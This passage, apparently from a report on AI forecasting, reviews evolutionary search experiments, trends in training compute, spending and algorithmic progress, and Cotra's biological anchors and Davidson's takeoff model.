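Shulman and Bostrom suggested that engineers could guide selection with progressively harder tests. Richard Lenski and colleagues had already tried something similar in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003). They used Avida, a system in which short computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for processor time. They wrote the first program by hand, and it could copy itself but not perform any logic operations. The hardest task was EQU, an operation that compares two strings of bits and shows where they match.

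In 50 populations, programs earned processor time for performing the operation EQU or any of eight simpler operations, and 23 of these populations evolved EQU. In another 50 populations, only EQU earned a reward, and none evolved it. No particular intermediate step was essential, so an engineer might not need exactly the right sequence of tests.

These figures give a minimum estimate of how much intermediate rewards reduce the search needed. With no successes in 50 attempts, the true success rate without intermediate rewards could be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. The success rate with them was 46%, at least about eight times the rate without them. The experiment was too small to measure the actual factor, which could be a thousand or a billion.

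The researchers also knew in advance which simple operations could be combined into EQU. For general intelligence, an engineer would have to guess which abilities lead to which, and a bad guess could guide selection into a local optimum.

### Evolution strategies against gradient-based training

Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI brought evolution strategies (ES) back into deep learning with *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017). In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward, usually using gradients. They compared ES with a standard reinforcement-learning method on 51 Atari games. An hour of ES used about as much computation as a day of the standard method, which ran on far fewer processors. ES did better on 23 games and worse on 28. It needed three to ten times as much game data, but each step took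 less computation because ES doesn't use backpropagation.

The networks started from random parameters, though people had designed both the networks and the games. The close result does not mean that selection is generally as efficient as gradient descent, because reinforcement learning, like selection, has only a score to learn from, and it has to work out which of many earlier actions contributed to that score. A network trained to predict the next word of a text gets an error for every word, and backpropagation can assign that error to individual parameters.

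Until recently, few researchers expected ES to work on large language models, which have billions of parameters. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, cite an earlier analysis in which the difficulty of searching over parameters grew with the square of their number. They nevertheless used ES to change every parameter of existing Qwen and Llama models, with a population of only 30. The task was Countdown, in which a model has to combine given numbers to make a target, such as 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3.

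| Model | Accuracy before | Best reinforcement-learning result | ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen-2.5, 3 billion | 10.0% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

Qiu and colleagues tuned the reinforcement-learning methods separately for each model but used the same ES settings throughout. ES also outperformed those methods on the other three models tested. One arithmetic puzzle is a narrow basis for comparing two methods, but ES could only have worked with so small a population if few directions in parameter space mattered. If all 7 billion parameters had mattered independently, an estimate from 30 copies would have had a cosine of about 0.00007 with the true gradient, making it practically useless.

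This is plausible because gradient descent had already trained the models on enormous amounts of text. The 7-billion-parameter model could solve nearly a third of the puzzles before ES began. ES seems to have strengthened existing abilities, so the small population is weak evidence of how many candidates would be needed to evolve those abilities from nothing.

Sarkar and colleagues came closer to a test from scratch. They reduced the cost of each candidate by giving the random changes a simple structure, which made training about a hundred times faster for models with a billion parameters. They then trained a new language model with populations ranging from 2 to 1,048,576. (They put the largest population in Salimans's experiments at 1,440, while Qiu and colleagues give 10,000 or more for earlier work, including his. Salimans's team used up to 1,440 processor cores, so the two papers may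 be counting different things.)

The evolved model's prediction error was 3.40 bits per byte of text, lower than the 3.58 of a model trained with backpropagation. But the two models had different designs. The evolved one used only 8-bit integers and the other used 32-bit floating-point numbers, so the result does not isolate the effect of the training method.

The population size gives a better estimate of the computation required. Each update used 16 pieces of text. If each of the roughly one million candidates processed at least one of them, an update took at least a million forward runs. Backpropagation on all 16 would take the equivalent of about 48 forward runs. The evolutionary update would therefore have used at least 20,000 times as much computation, or 4.3 orders of magnitude more. This comparison doesn't account for integer operations being less demanding, or for the two methods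 possibly needing different numbers of updates.

Sarkar and colleagues found that training from scratch required large populations. They concluded that methods with only two tests per update, which other researchers have used to adjust existing models, were unsuitable for it. This fits the idea that many more directions matter when a model has not yet learned anything. Even here, the network's design and the text came from human brains.

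"Evolution" is also a slightly misleading name for these methods. Sarkar and colleagues prove that the ES update converges to the ordinary gradient if the random changes are small enough for the number of parameters. *GO-EA in the light of SGD* (2023) reports a similar result for a class of algorithms based on a model from population genetics, and demonstrates it on recognising handwritten digits. Such algorithms do roughly what gradient descent does, but need extra compute to evaluate a population and estimate the direction from it.

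Evolution strategies (ES) are most useful where backpropagation can't calculate which way to change a model's weights. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses ES to train a model on the relation between its answer to a question and its separate answer about whether it knows. Standard training processes the two as independent inputs, so it cannot calculate a gradient across them. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) compares ES with reinforcement learning on math problems by checking whether at least one of several attempts is correct. Both papers start with trained language models.

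### Evolving programs

In a pessimistic survey of the field up to 2018, Yampolskiy found no case in which anyone had evolved non-trivial software from scratch without human help. He counted a program as non-trivial if an average experienced programmer would need at least an hour to write it. Most published results were toy problems or improvements to existing designs, and one review he quotes found no evolved program with more than two nested loops.

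Yampolskiy's most striking example is a system that evolved programs to print short messages. It took 5,700 generations to produce "hi" and 6,057,200, about a thousand times as many, to produce "I love all humans". The longer message has 15 more characters, so with 27 possible symbols (the letters and a space), blind guessing would have taken 27¹⁵, or about 3e21, times as long. Selection must therefore have been building on partly correct programs, which contradicts Yampolskiy's view that "Brute Forcing Strings" would have been a fairer title for the paper.

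Yampolskiy considers several explanations for the lack of progress, including a flaw in Darwin's theory, which he treats as a last resort. Two of the others lead to very different forecasts. Faster computers will help if the problem is that researchers have had far too little computing power, but they may hardly matter if working programs are scattered through an enormous space with no path of small improvements between them.

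Koza's long run shows how weak the evidence against evolutionary search is. The run used 2.5e18 FLOP, which is about a quarter of a microsecond of natural evolution at Cotra's rate of 1e25 FLOP/s. We would expect a run that small to fail to produce anything like an animal's brain, whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve. Yampolskiy himself notes that artificial neural networks also performed badly before 2010, and that this turned out to be mainly because data and computing power were in short supply.

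Yet his second explanation can't be dismissed, because computer code is brittle. Changing one character often stops a program from working, while a genome tolerates many mutations. Yampolskiy adopts this explanation in his conclusion, although he says earlier in the paper that it would also imply that the accepted account of the origin of species is wrong. Life did evolve through a vast, discrete space of genomes, which is a reason to doubt that the explanation holds for every search of such a space. Lenski's populations also evolved EQU by searching a space of programs, although a programmer could probably have written it in well under an hour. How well evolutionary search works may depend largely on how the code represents a design.

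Hannun (2021), in *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, notes that DNA controls how the body's parts grow rather than listing them directly. In early experiments, simulated evolution solved harder problems much faster with indirect codes of this kind than with direct ones. Hannun found that evolutionary algorithms had brought only limited improvements to the best machine learning of the time. He suspected that people had chosen poor codes, fitness tests and rules of reproduction, and suggested letting these evolve as well.

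Since then, researchers have changed the source of mutations. In AlphaEvolve, which Alexander Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2025, large language models propose edits to a program, and an automatic test scores the results. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49. That is non-trivial by Yampolskiy's standard, but the search did not start from scratch, because people supplied an initial program and the test, and the language models had learned to program from human code.

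The Darwin Gödel Machine, by Jenny Zhang and colleagues (2025), applies the same idea to a programming assistant that edits its own code. Over 80 rounds, its score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. The language model behind the assistant stayed fixed, and only the code around it evolved. Eighty rounds is far fewer than the six million generations for a four-word message, but a language model's suggestions are far from random. A fair comparison with nature's computation would have to include at least the training of that model, and also account for the human work it learned from.

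Experiments on artificial life begin with much less. In *Computational Life* (2024), Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues let short random programs run together and modify one another, without any fitness function, and programs that copied themselves often appeared. Hannun calls this emergent evolution, in which even reproduction has to arise by itself. But an engineer can write a self-copying program in a few lines, and the important step is getting from such a program to anything like an animal.

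Starting a simulation at a later stage of evolution takes less computation but requires the engineer to design a more complicated organism. Using his own rough judgement of complexity, Hannun puts the best compromise around the first large multicellular organisms, close to the start of Cotra's count. An engineer could measure s directly by starting there, evolving something that matches a nematode's behaviour, and comparing the computation used with a biological estimate for the same stage. None of the experiments above did this, and even a large saving at that stage might not continue through to human intelligence.

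### Whether inefficiency makes the figure a poor guide

The alignment researcher Marius Hobbhahn (2022), in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, reduces the weight of Cotra's evolution anchor from 10% to 3%. He argues that gradient descent is much more efficient than evolutionary algorithms, and that engineers can use human knowledge to skip large parts of evolution. He gives no number for either advantage in the summary of his argument, and Ahuja and Schmidt list the effect on the anchor as downward but not quantified.

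The experiments support his claim about efficiency for tasks where someone has a suitable network and an error to reduce. Sarkar and colleagues' rough factor of 20,000 comes from such a task. On tasks that provide only a score, ES has matched or beaten gradient-based reinforcement learning, so the advantage of gradient-based methods is far from universal.

The efficiency of gradient descent lowers M, the least computation needed by any method, but it doesn't change the anchor's quantity, which is how much computation animal brains performed. Hobbhahn is therefore right to lower the anchor's weight instead of subtracting orders of magnitude from the 1e41. The figure can remain a valid upper limit even if engineers are unlikely to need anything close to it.

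However, Cotra included the anchor for the case where researchers cannot get transformative AI by training networks on the tasks her other hypotheses describe. Gradient descent's success at predicting text is weak evidence about that case, because the difficulty would be finding the right design or task. Hobbhahn's argument about human knowledge is more relevant. AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine show that a search can make progress with few candidates when its mutations draw on what people already know, but they have shown this only on problems where a program can check the answer quickly.

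## Measured trends in compute, spending and algorithms

Moore's law, as Shulman and Bostrom applied it, adds about 0.15 orders of magnitude a year to the computation a project can afford. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (November 2026), the compute used to train the largest language models has grown much faster since 2020, by a factor of five (0.7 orders of magnitude) a year. Most of the difference comes from higher spending, as the cost of a training run has risen about 3.5-fold each year. Chip performance per dollar improves only slightly faster than Shulman and Bostrom assumed. Better algorithms have also reduced the compute needed for a given level of performance, though estimates of the yearly reduction range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold.

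### The largest training runs

Few developers now publish how much compute they used, so researchers have to work it out. One way is to count the arithmetic in the model. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word): two to run the network forwards and four for backpropagation. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens, so its training took about

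6 × 1.75e11 × 3e11 = 3e23 FLOP

The other way to estimate compute is to multiply the number of chips by their speed and running time. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has a peak speed of about 1e15 FLOP/s. In a hypothetical run, 100,000 H100s working at 40% of that speed for 100 days would perform about 3.5e26 FLOP.

Epoch AI sorts its compute estimates into three classes, accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 30. When a developer discloses too little for either method, Epoch AI has estimated compute by comparing the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. These estimates are of little use for studying how performance depends on compute, because they are based on an assumed relationship between the two. They distort the growth rate less, because compute has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020 and a tenfold error in one model equals less than a year and a half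 of growth. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the growth rate is 4x to 6x a year. Over the longer period since 2010, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* shows the compute of notable models growing by 4.4x a year.

The first known run above 1e26 FLOP was xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025, according to Epoch AI. Grok 4 followed that July with about 5e26 FLOP, and Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known run in September 2026. If the trend had continued, the largest run would have reached about 4e27 FLOP by November 2026. The largest known data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s and could perform that much computation in about eleven weeks at 40% of peak speed. It is not publicly known whether anyone has completed a run that large, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) warns that data on closed models are limited after early 2025.

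Developers may also have had less reason to make the final training run as large as possible. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on post-training (training after a model has learned to predict text) and applied it to a smaller model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that testers did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, perhaps because it lacked algorithmic improvements that other companies had made.

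### Chips, money and time

The growth in training compute is the growth in spending per run multiplied by the growth in computation per dollar:

3.5 × 1.49 = 5.2

Epoch AI calculated the second number by dividing the combined peak performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by the inflation-adjusted dollars spent on them. This performance per dollar grew by 49% a year between early 2023 and the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. It grew by 6% a year until mid-2024, then by about 100% a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

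Three years with a single jump are a weak basis for a long-run rate, but longer comparisons give fairly similar rates. Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 of 2016, also an average gain of 49% a year over nine years. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) covers the mid-2000s to 2025 and finds that 16-bit performance doubled every 1.43 years while prices doubled every 5.03 years. Performance per dollar therefore doubled about every two years, or grew by 41% a year, the rate Shulman and Bostrom used.

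These are peak speeds, and a chip reaches its peak only if memory supplies data fast enough. The same paper finds that memory size and bandwidth doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. Bandwidth per dollar would then take about ten years to double, so a computation limited by memory gains far less from new chips.

Some of the extra spending pays for longer runs. Epoch AI finds that training time has grown by 1.4x a year since 2020, without which a fivefold trend would have been 3.6-fold. There is a limit to how long a run should last, because a developer who waits can start with better chips and algorithms. Suppose these improve together at a continuous rate g. A run that has to end on a fixed date and lasts for a time L achieves an amount of useful work proportional to

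L × e^(−gL)

This is greatest when the run length L is 1/g. Epoch's median inputs are improvements of 3x a year in algorithms and 1.35x a year in hardware, so g is ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.4 per year, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch expects training runs to reach that length around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If algorithms improve by 10x a year, the best length is 4.6 months, which the trend in run length passed in 2025.

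Company budgets have grown at similar rates, although they also cover research and serving customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's commitment for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

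### Measuring algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. To measure it, Hernandez and Brown (2020), whom Astral Codex Ten cites as Cotra's main source, retrained six image classifiers until each matched the accuracy AlexNet achieved in 2012. The most efficient classifier of 2019 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. Efficiency therefore improved about 1.7x a year (44^(1/7)) over those seven years, halving the compute needed about every 16 months.

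Language models are harder to compare, because nobody retrains old and new designs to the same score at full scale. One can instead compare the performance of models trained with the same amount of compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b of 2025 used about as much training compute as GPT-3 of 2020, but it does much better on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. One then estimates how much compute the older kind of model would have needed to match the newer score. If it had needed 1,000 times as much, the average gain over those five years would be 1,000^(1/5), or about 4x a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a guide by Anson Ho, derives 2x to 5x a year from the actual scores.

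With more models, researchers can fit a statistical relation between compute, performance and date, as Ho and colleagues did in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). In their fit, a later publication date reduces a language model's prediction error in the same way as a larger network or more training text. They concluded that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, a nearly 3x reduction each year. Most benchmarks are useful for such a fit only briefly, because models soon reach near-perfect scores. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and other colleagues therefore developed a statistical method to put many benchmarks on a common scale.

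The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organization concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. For each level of capability, he drew a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The median line showed the compute needed falling by a factor of 16 a year. A weighted average, with weights he chose himself, gave a factor of about 60.

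The last column shows what each rate would mean for a level of performance that took 1e26 FLOP when someone first reached it.

| Estimate | What it tracks | Yearly reduction | Compute needed two years later (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy, 2012–2019 | 1.7x | 3e25 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Training on text, 2012–2023 | 3x | 1e25 |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | All training, as of February 2026 | 10x | 1e24 |
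| MIRI, median | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16x | 4e23 |
| MIRI, weighted average | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 60x | 3e22 |

Ho's own best guess in February 2026 was 10x a year for all training, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. He added that the guess might change from day to day.

Algorithmic progress can also be estimated from prices. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by 5x to 10x a year. After removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, they estimated algorithmic progress at around 3x a year, as quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. This figure measures the efficiency of running a model rather than training one, so its agreement with the 2024 estimate may be a coincidence.

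### Why the estimates differ

Astral Codex Ten says the measured speed of algorithmic progress varies by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks, and attributes Cotra's slow rate to her reliance on an easy one. Researchers had already found most of the easy improvements for a task like AlexNet's, whereas the hardest tasks still leave a lot of room for improvement. Nobody knows which kind of task general intelligence resembles, since nobody has built it. Cotra thought narrow benchmarks would exaggerate progress because researchers can optimize for them directly.

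The estimates also cover different stages of training. The 2024 study leaves out post-training, as Epoch AI notes, while MIRI's estimate includes it. Since late 2024, post-training has produced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

MIRI's figures measure how quickly later developers match what others have already done. Later developers can use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a more capable "teacher" model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. The first developer to build a generally intelligent system will have no such teacher, so a catch-up rate is probably too high for forecasting when that system will arrive. However, Ho points out that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast progress.

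The fastest estimates are unreliable because they rest on small samples. Some trend lines fitted to a handful of models give 30,000x a year, which Ho considers an obvious outlier. MIRI's weighted average depends heavily on lines that start from Grok 3. If Grok 3 used more compute than its performance required, almost any later model would look like rapid progress. In a comment on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the researcher says he prefers the median for this reason. He also found steep slopes at levels that don't involve such models, and he expects that the missing proprietary models make his estimate too low.

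The statistical approach has a different weakness. Ho admits that one of his papers assumed all companies had equally good software at any given time, which is false. Parker Whitfill argued that correcting this could reduce the estimated growth rate by a factor of up to nine.

A more basic problem is that the gain from a new algorithm can depend on the amount of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared a modern Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 1e15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3e16 FLOP. If the advantage keeps growing at that rate, it reaches about 14,000 times at 1e23 FLOP. The paper's own extrapolation, which includes other improvements, is over 20,000 times.

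In these two measurements, the advantage grows roughly as compute to the power 0.42. When compute grows fivefold in a year, the advantage therefore grows by 5^0.42, or about 2x, even if nobody invents anything. The full estimate for 1e23 FLOP in *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* is only slightly higher, at 2.23x a year. The paper attributes most of the gain to two changes: the switch to Transformers and the later discovery that developers should train smaller models on more text. The other innovations tested in the paper add up to less than 10x.

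There is little evidence for this at large scales. The experiments used at most 1e18 FLOP, so the result for 1e23 is an extrapolation over five orders of magnitude. They also left out better data, which Ho suspects accounts for most of the gain. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so if efficiency grew 10x a year, the newer model should be about a million times as efficient. Their designs don't differ nearly enough to explain that. Meanwhile, companies have moved from raw web pages to filtered and synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about, and they spend billions of dollars on it.

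### Effective compute

Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a base year. If physical compute grows 5x a year and algorithms improve 3x, effective compute grows 15x a year, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. Astral Codex Ten uses 3.6x for physical compute and 3.0x for algorithms, which give 10.7x before rounding. Combining 5x for physical compute with Ho's 10x for algorithms gives 50x. A gap of ten orders of magnitude would take nearly ten years to close at 10.7x a year and about six at 50x.

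Multiplying the rates assumes that each would continue without the other. That assumption is wrong if algorithmic gains depend on scale, because a slowdown in physical compute would also slow the measured progress in algorithms. With the exponent of 0.42, if compute growth fell from 5x to 1.5x a year, the part of algorithmic progress that comes from scale would fall from 2x to 1.2x a year.

Cotra's compute requirements assume 2020 methods, so they already include the gain from switching from LSTMs to Transformers, which were introduced in 2017. Counting that whole gain again would make the forecast date too early.

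Effective compute is also becoming a less complete measure of what makes models better. It was designed when almost all training compute went into predicting text, and performance depended on that training. Developers now also use reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and programming, and Ho found too little public data to establish how fast the compute for it is growing. Reasoning models also use more compute on each answer, which the training total leaves out. Since the first of them in September 2024, the best score on Epoch's index of capabilities has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without such reasoning. Counting these gains as algorithmic progress would leave out what users pay for the extra compute each time they run the model.

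Most of an AI company's compute now goes to work other than final training runs. OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and in 2025 it was split roughly evenly between research and serving users. Final runs probably used less than half of the research compute. A company could therefore make one run much larger by taking chips from other work, but it would have to give up revenue or experiments.

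### How long the growth can last

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, regard compute trends as one of the few forecasting inputs with predictive value, because they follow from hardware economics. The same economics limit how long the trends can continue.

Power has been less of an obstacle than many expected. Developers can build a gigawatt-scale data center in about two years, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record power capacity of a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. According to Epoch AI, computing capacity at the largest site has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3x a year. Training runs have also lengthened by 1.4x a year, and together these give growth of 4.6x a year, close to the trend in training compute. Known plans imply slower growth. Meta's Hyperion site should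 have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, which implies that the record will grow only slightly more than 2x a year from November 2026. A developer could also train across several sites, though the engineering would be harder.

Chips are a tighter constraint. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by 2.5x a year since 2024, down from about 6x in 2023. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. In 2025, the bottlenecks were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor in one unit. By May 2026, memory accounted for nearly two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components. With chips scarce, the hourly price of renting one rose by about 30% in early 2026, even as new chips became more cost-effective.

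The leading developers' compute has grown faster than the supply of chips because they have taken a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, a 20% share becomes 80% within five years. If the world's compute grows by only 2.5x a year, the rate for new chips, it takes about three years. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the whole industry's.

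Sustaining 4x growth a year from then on would require the world to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centers every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Josh You, who made the calculation, thinks this is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. Spending at the five largest cloud companies is already growing by about 70% a year, while the cash from their operations is growing by 23%, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. On those trends, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. These companies can also borrow or sell shares, as Alphabet did when it raised $85 billion. An Epoch study of Anthropic concluded in August 2026 that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

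Cotra caps spending on a single run at 1% of GDP, which would be about $330 billion for the United States. OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 is less than a sixth of that. If a run cost $5 billion, a hypothetical figure equal to a tenth of OpenAI's budget, and the cost grew 3.5x a year, it would reach the cap in a little over three years.

Data could also run short. If developers follow the rule that a model's size and its training text should grow in proportion, the amount of text rises with the square root of compute, so fivefold annual growth in compute requires 2.2 times as much text each year. Synthetic text and reinforcement learning reduce the dependence on human writing, but they also use compute, because a model has to generate the text or attempt the tasks.

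Epoch AI writes on its trends page that the growth in compute and cost appears set to continue through 2030, which is hard to reconcile with You's analysis. Financial analysts expect spending growth to slow much earlier. Their consensus, shown in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, is that spending by the large cloud companies will rise from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then stay nearly flat until 2030. With flat spending, the computing power bought each year would grow only as fast as price-performance, about 1.5x (0.17 orders of magnitude) a year. But analysts' recent forecasts have been far too low. The Next Web (2026) reports that their consensus for 2026 spending rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July.

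## Forecasting models and how well they have done

A forecaster who is unsure how much computation general intelligence needs can use a probability distribution instead of a single compute requirement. Cotra built hers from six hypotheses and compared each one, year by year, with the compute a project could afford. If wᵢ is the weight on hypothesis i and S(t) is the effective compute affordable in year t, then

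P(transformative AI by year t) = Σ wᵢ × P(requirement under hypothesis i ≤ S(t))

The evolution anchor is one term in this sum. Most later models keep S(t) but find the requirement in some other way.

### Cotra's six hypotheses

The medians below assume the methods of 2020.

| Hypothesis | What determines the requirement | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A human brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 1e28 | 5% |
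| Short horizon | A network that does about ten times as much computation per second as a human brain, with feedback after seconds or minutes | 1e31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, with feedback after years | 3e33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | The same network as for the short horizon, with feedback after hours or days | 3e34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same network, with feedback after months or years | 1e38 | 15% |
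| Evolution | The computation of all animal brains since the first neurons | 1e41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than any hypothesis predicts | not estimated | 10% |

The three horizon hypotheses differ only in how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network made it better or worse. A network that predicts the next word finds out almost at once, while one that runs a company might have to wait for years. The training compute is

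F × H × D

F is the computation per second of experience, which Cotra put at 1e16 FLOP, ten times her central figure for the human brain. H is the horizon, the length in seconds of one stretch of experience. D is the number of stretches needed to train the network, which grows almost in proportion to its parameter count of about 3e14. With a horizon of one year and one stretch per parameter, the total is 1e16 × 3e7 × 3e14, or about 1e38 FLOP.

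Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. A system that must master new skills over months, as people do, may need to practice over months. But it might learn most of what it needs from short tasks and require only a few long ones. To illustrate this, she considered horizons from one second to a billion seconds and assigned a fixed share of the remaining training data to each in turn, starting with the shortest. Raising that share from 20% to 80% shortens the average horizon from 4.4 years to 15 minutes and reduces the compute requirement by about five orders of magnitude.

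The genome hypothesis reduces the number of parameters instead. Evolution searched over genomes of about 7.5e8 bytes, which grow into far larger brains, and engineers might find a similarly compact code. Cotra doubted they could find one quickly. She pointed out that a mouse's genome is about as long as a human's. By the same reasoning, a mouse-sized network that learns new video games as well as a person should have cost only about $2 million to train, but nobody had built one.

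The lifetime anchor starts from 1e24 FLOP, which is 1e15 FLOP/s for 1e9 seconds. Cotra raised the median by three orders of magnitude, partly because AI systems need far more practice than people. GPT-3 read about as much text as a person could in 100 lifetimes, and AlphaStar played StarCraft for 10,000 lifetimes. Children also start with brains that evolved to learn about faces, language and physical objects. She then lowered the probability of any requirement below 1e27 FLOP, since companies could already afford such training runs and would probably have done them if they led to transformative AI. That raised the median to 1e28 FLOP.

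Cotra's 10% weight on evolution is the difference between two broader judgments. She thought there was an 80% chance that the long-horizon requirement or something smaller would be enough, and a 90% chance that evolution's total or something smaller would be. She could see a case for putting 25% on requirements above evolution's total, but not 50%.

### From requirements to dates

Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* lists most of Cotra's assumptions about the supply of computation. Cotra assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025, then double every two years until it approached 1% of GDP. The price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, and better algorithms would halve the compute requirement every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the hypothesis. According to Epoch AI, Cotra also expected prices to stop falling once they had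 dropped by six orders of magnitude, which would take about 50 years.

These inputs allow a rough reconstruction of the total computation affordable in 2050. A dollar bought about 1e17 FLOP in 2020, according to *Biological Anchors* (2022), a post by Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten. If the price halves twelve times by 2050, a dollar would then buy 4e20 FLOP. If US GDP grows 3% a year, 1% of it would be about $500 billion in 2050, enough to buy 2e32 FLOP. If better algorithms halve the computation required every three years, this would be equivalent to 2e35 FLOP with 2020 methods. That is seven times the medium-horizon median, but a five-hundredth of the long-horizon median and less than a hundred-thousandth of the evolution anchor.

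Cotra's model put the probability of transformative AI at about 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. In August 2022 she moved her own median to 2040. She had found that large companies got about ten times as much computation per dollar as she had assumed, because they had better chips, paid less for them and used them more fully. A factor of ten brings the date forward by only about three years at her growth rate, so most of the change must have had other causes.

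Hadshar also ran the model with inputs from a 2022 tournament of superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. They expected spending to double only every 8.4 years and prices to halve every 4.1 years. These inputs moved the median forecast from about 2050 to about 2090, with the biological hypotheses unchanged.

### Changing the weight on evolution

The effect of the evolution anchor can be approximated from the published results. Karnofsky's statement that a project could afford evolution's total computation by 2100 implies that this hypothesis alone gives about a 50% chance of transformative AI by then. The table uses an assumed 10% for 2050, because the computation a project could afford would still be nearly six orders of magnitude too small. "Rest scaled" in the table means that the other weights, including the one for "none of these", grow or shrink in proportion.

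| Weight on evolution | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, as in Cotra's report | 46% | 78% | 2052 |
| 0%, rest scaled up | 50% | 81% | 2050 |
| 0%, weight moved to "none of these" | 45% | 73% | about 2053 |
| 3%, rest scaled up | 49% | 80% | about 2051 |
| 20%, rest scaled down | 42% | 75% | 2054 to 2060 |

Replacing the assumed 10% with anything from 0 to 20% changes the figures for 2050 by only about one percentage point. The 3% row uses Hobbhahn's weight for the evolution anchor. His lower weight therefore explains hardly any of the difference between his forecast and Cotra's.

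Alexander tried something similar with Cotra's spreadsheet. He gave evolution a 20% weight, but also lowered the spending cap to 0.1% of GDP, slowed the fall in prices and changed several other inputs. The median moved to about 2065, but because he changed these inputs together, it is unclear how much of the shift came from evolution. In his later review on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander adds that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so keeping only the medium-horizon hypothesis barely changes the forecast.

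### Davidson's model of automated research

Cotra's model does not include AI helping to build better AI. Tom Davidson added this feedback in his *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), and he credits Carl Shulman with many of its core ideas. Davidson's model divides work into tasks, including research into chips and algorithms, and more effective compute lets AI perform a larger share of them. As AI takes over research tasks, research speeds up, effective compute grows faster, and AI can take over still more tasks. But each further improvement requires more research than the last, which slows this feedback.

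Davidson's central estimate is that an AI able to do every task needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as one able to do 20% of them. If effective compute grew 2.5x a year, that increase would take ten years. With feedback and the investment that useful AI attracts, he expected it to take about three.

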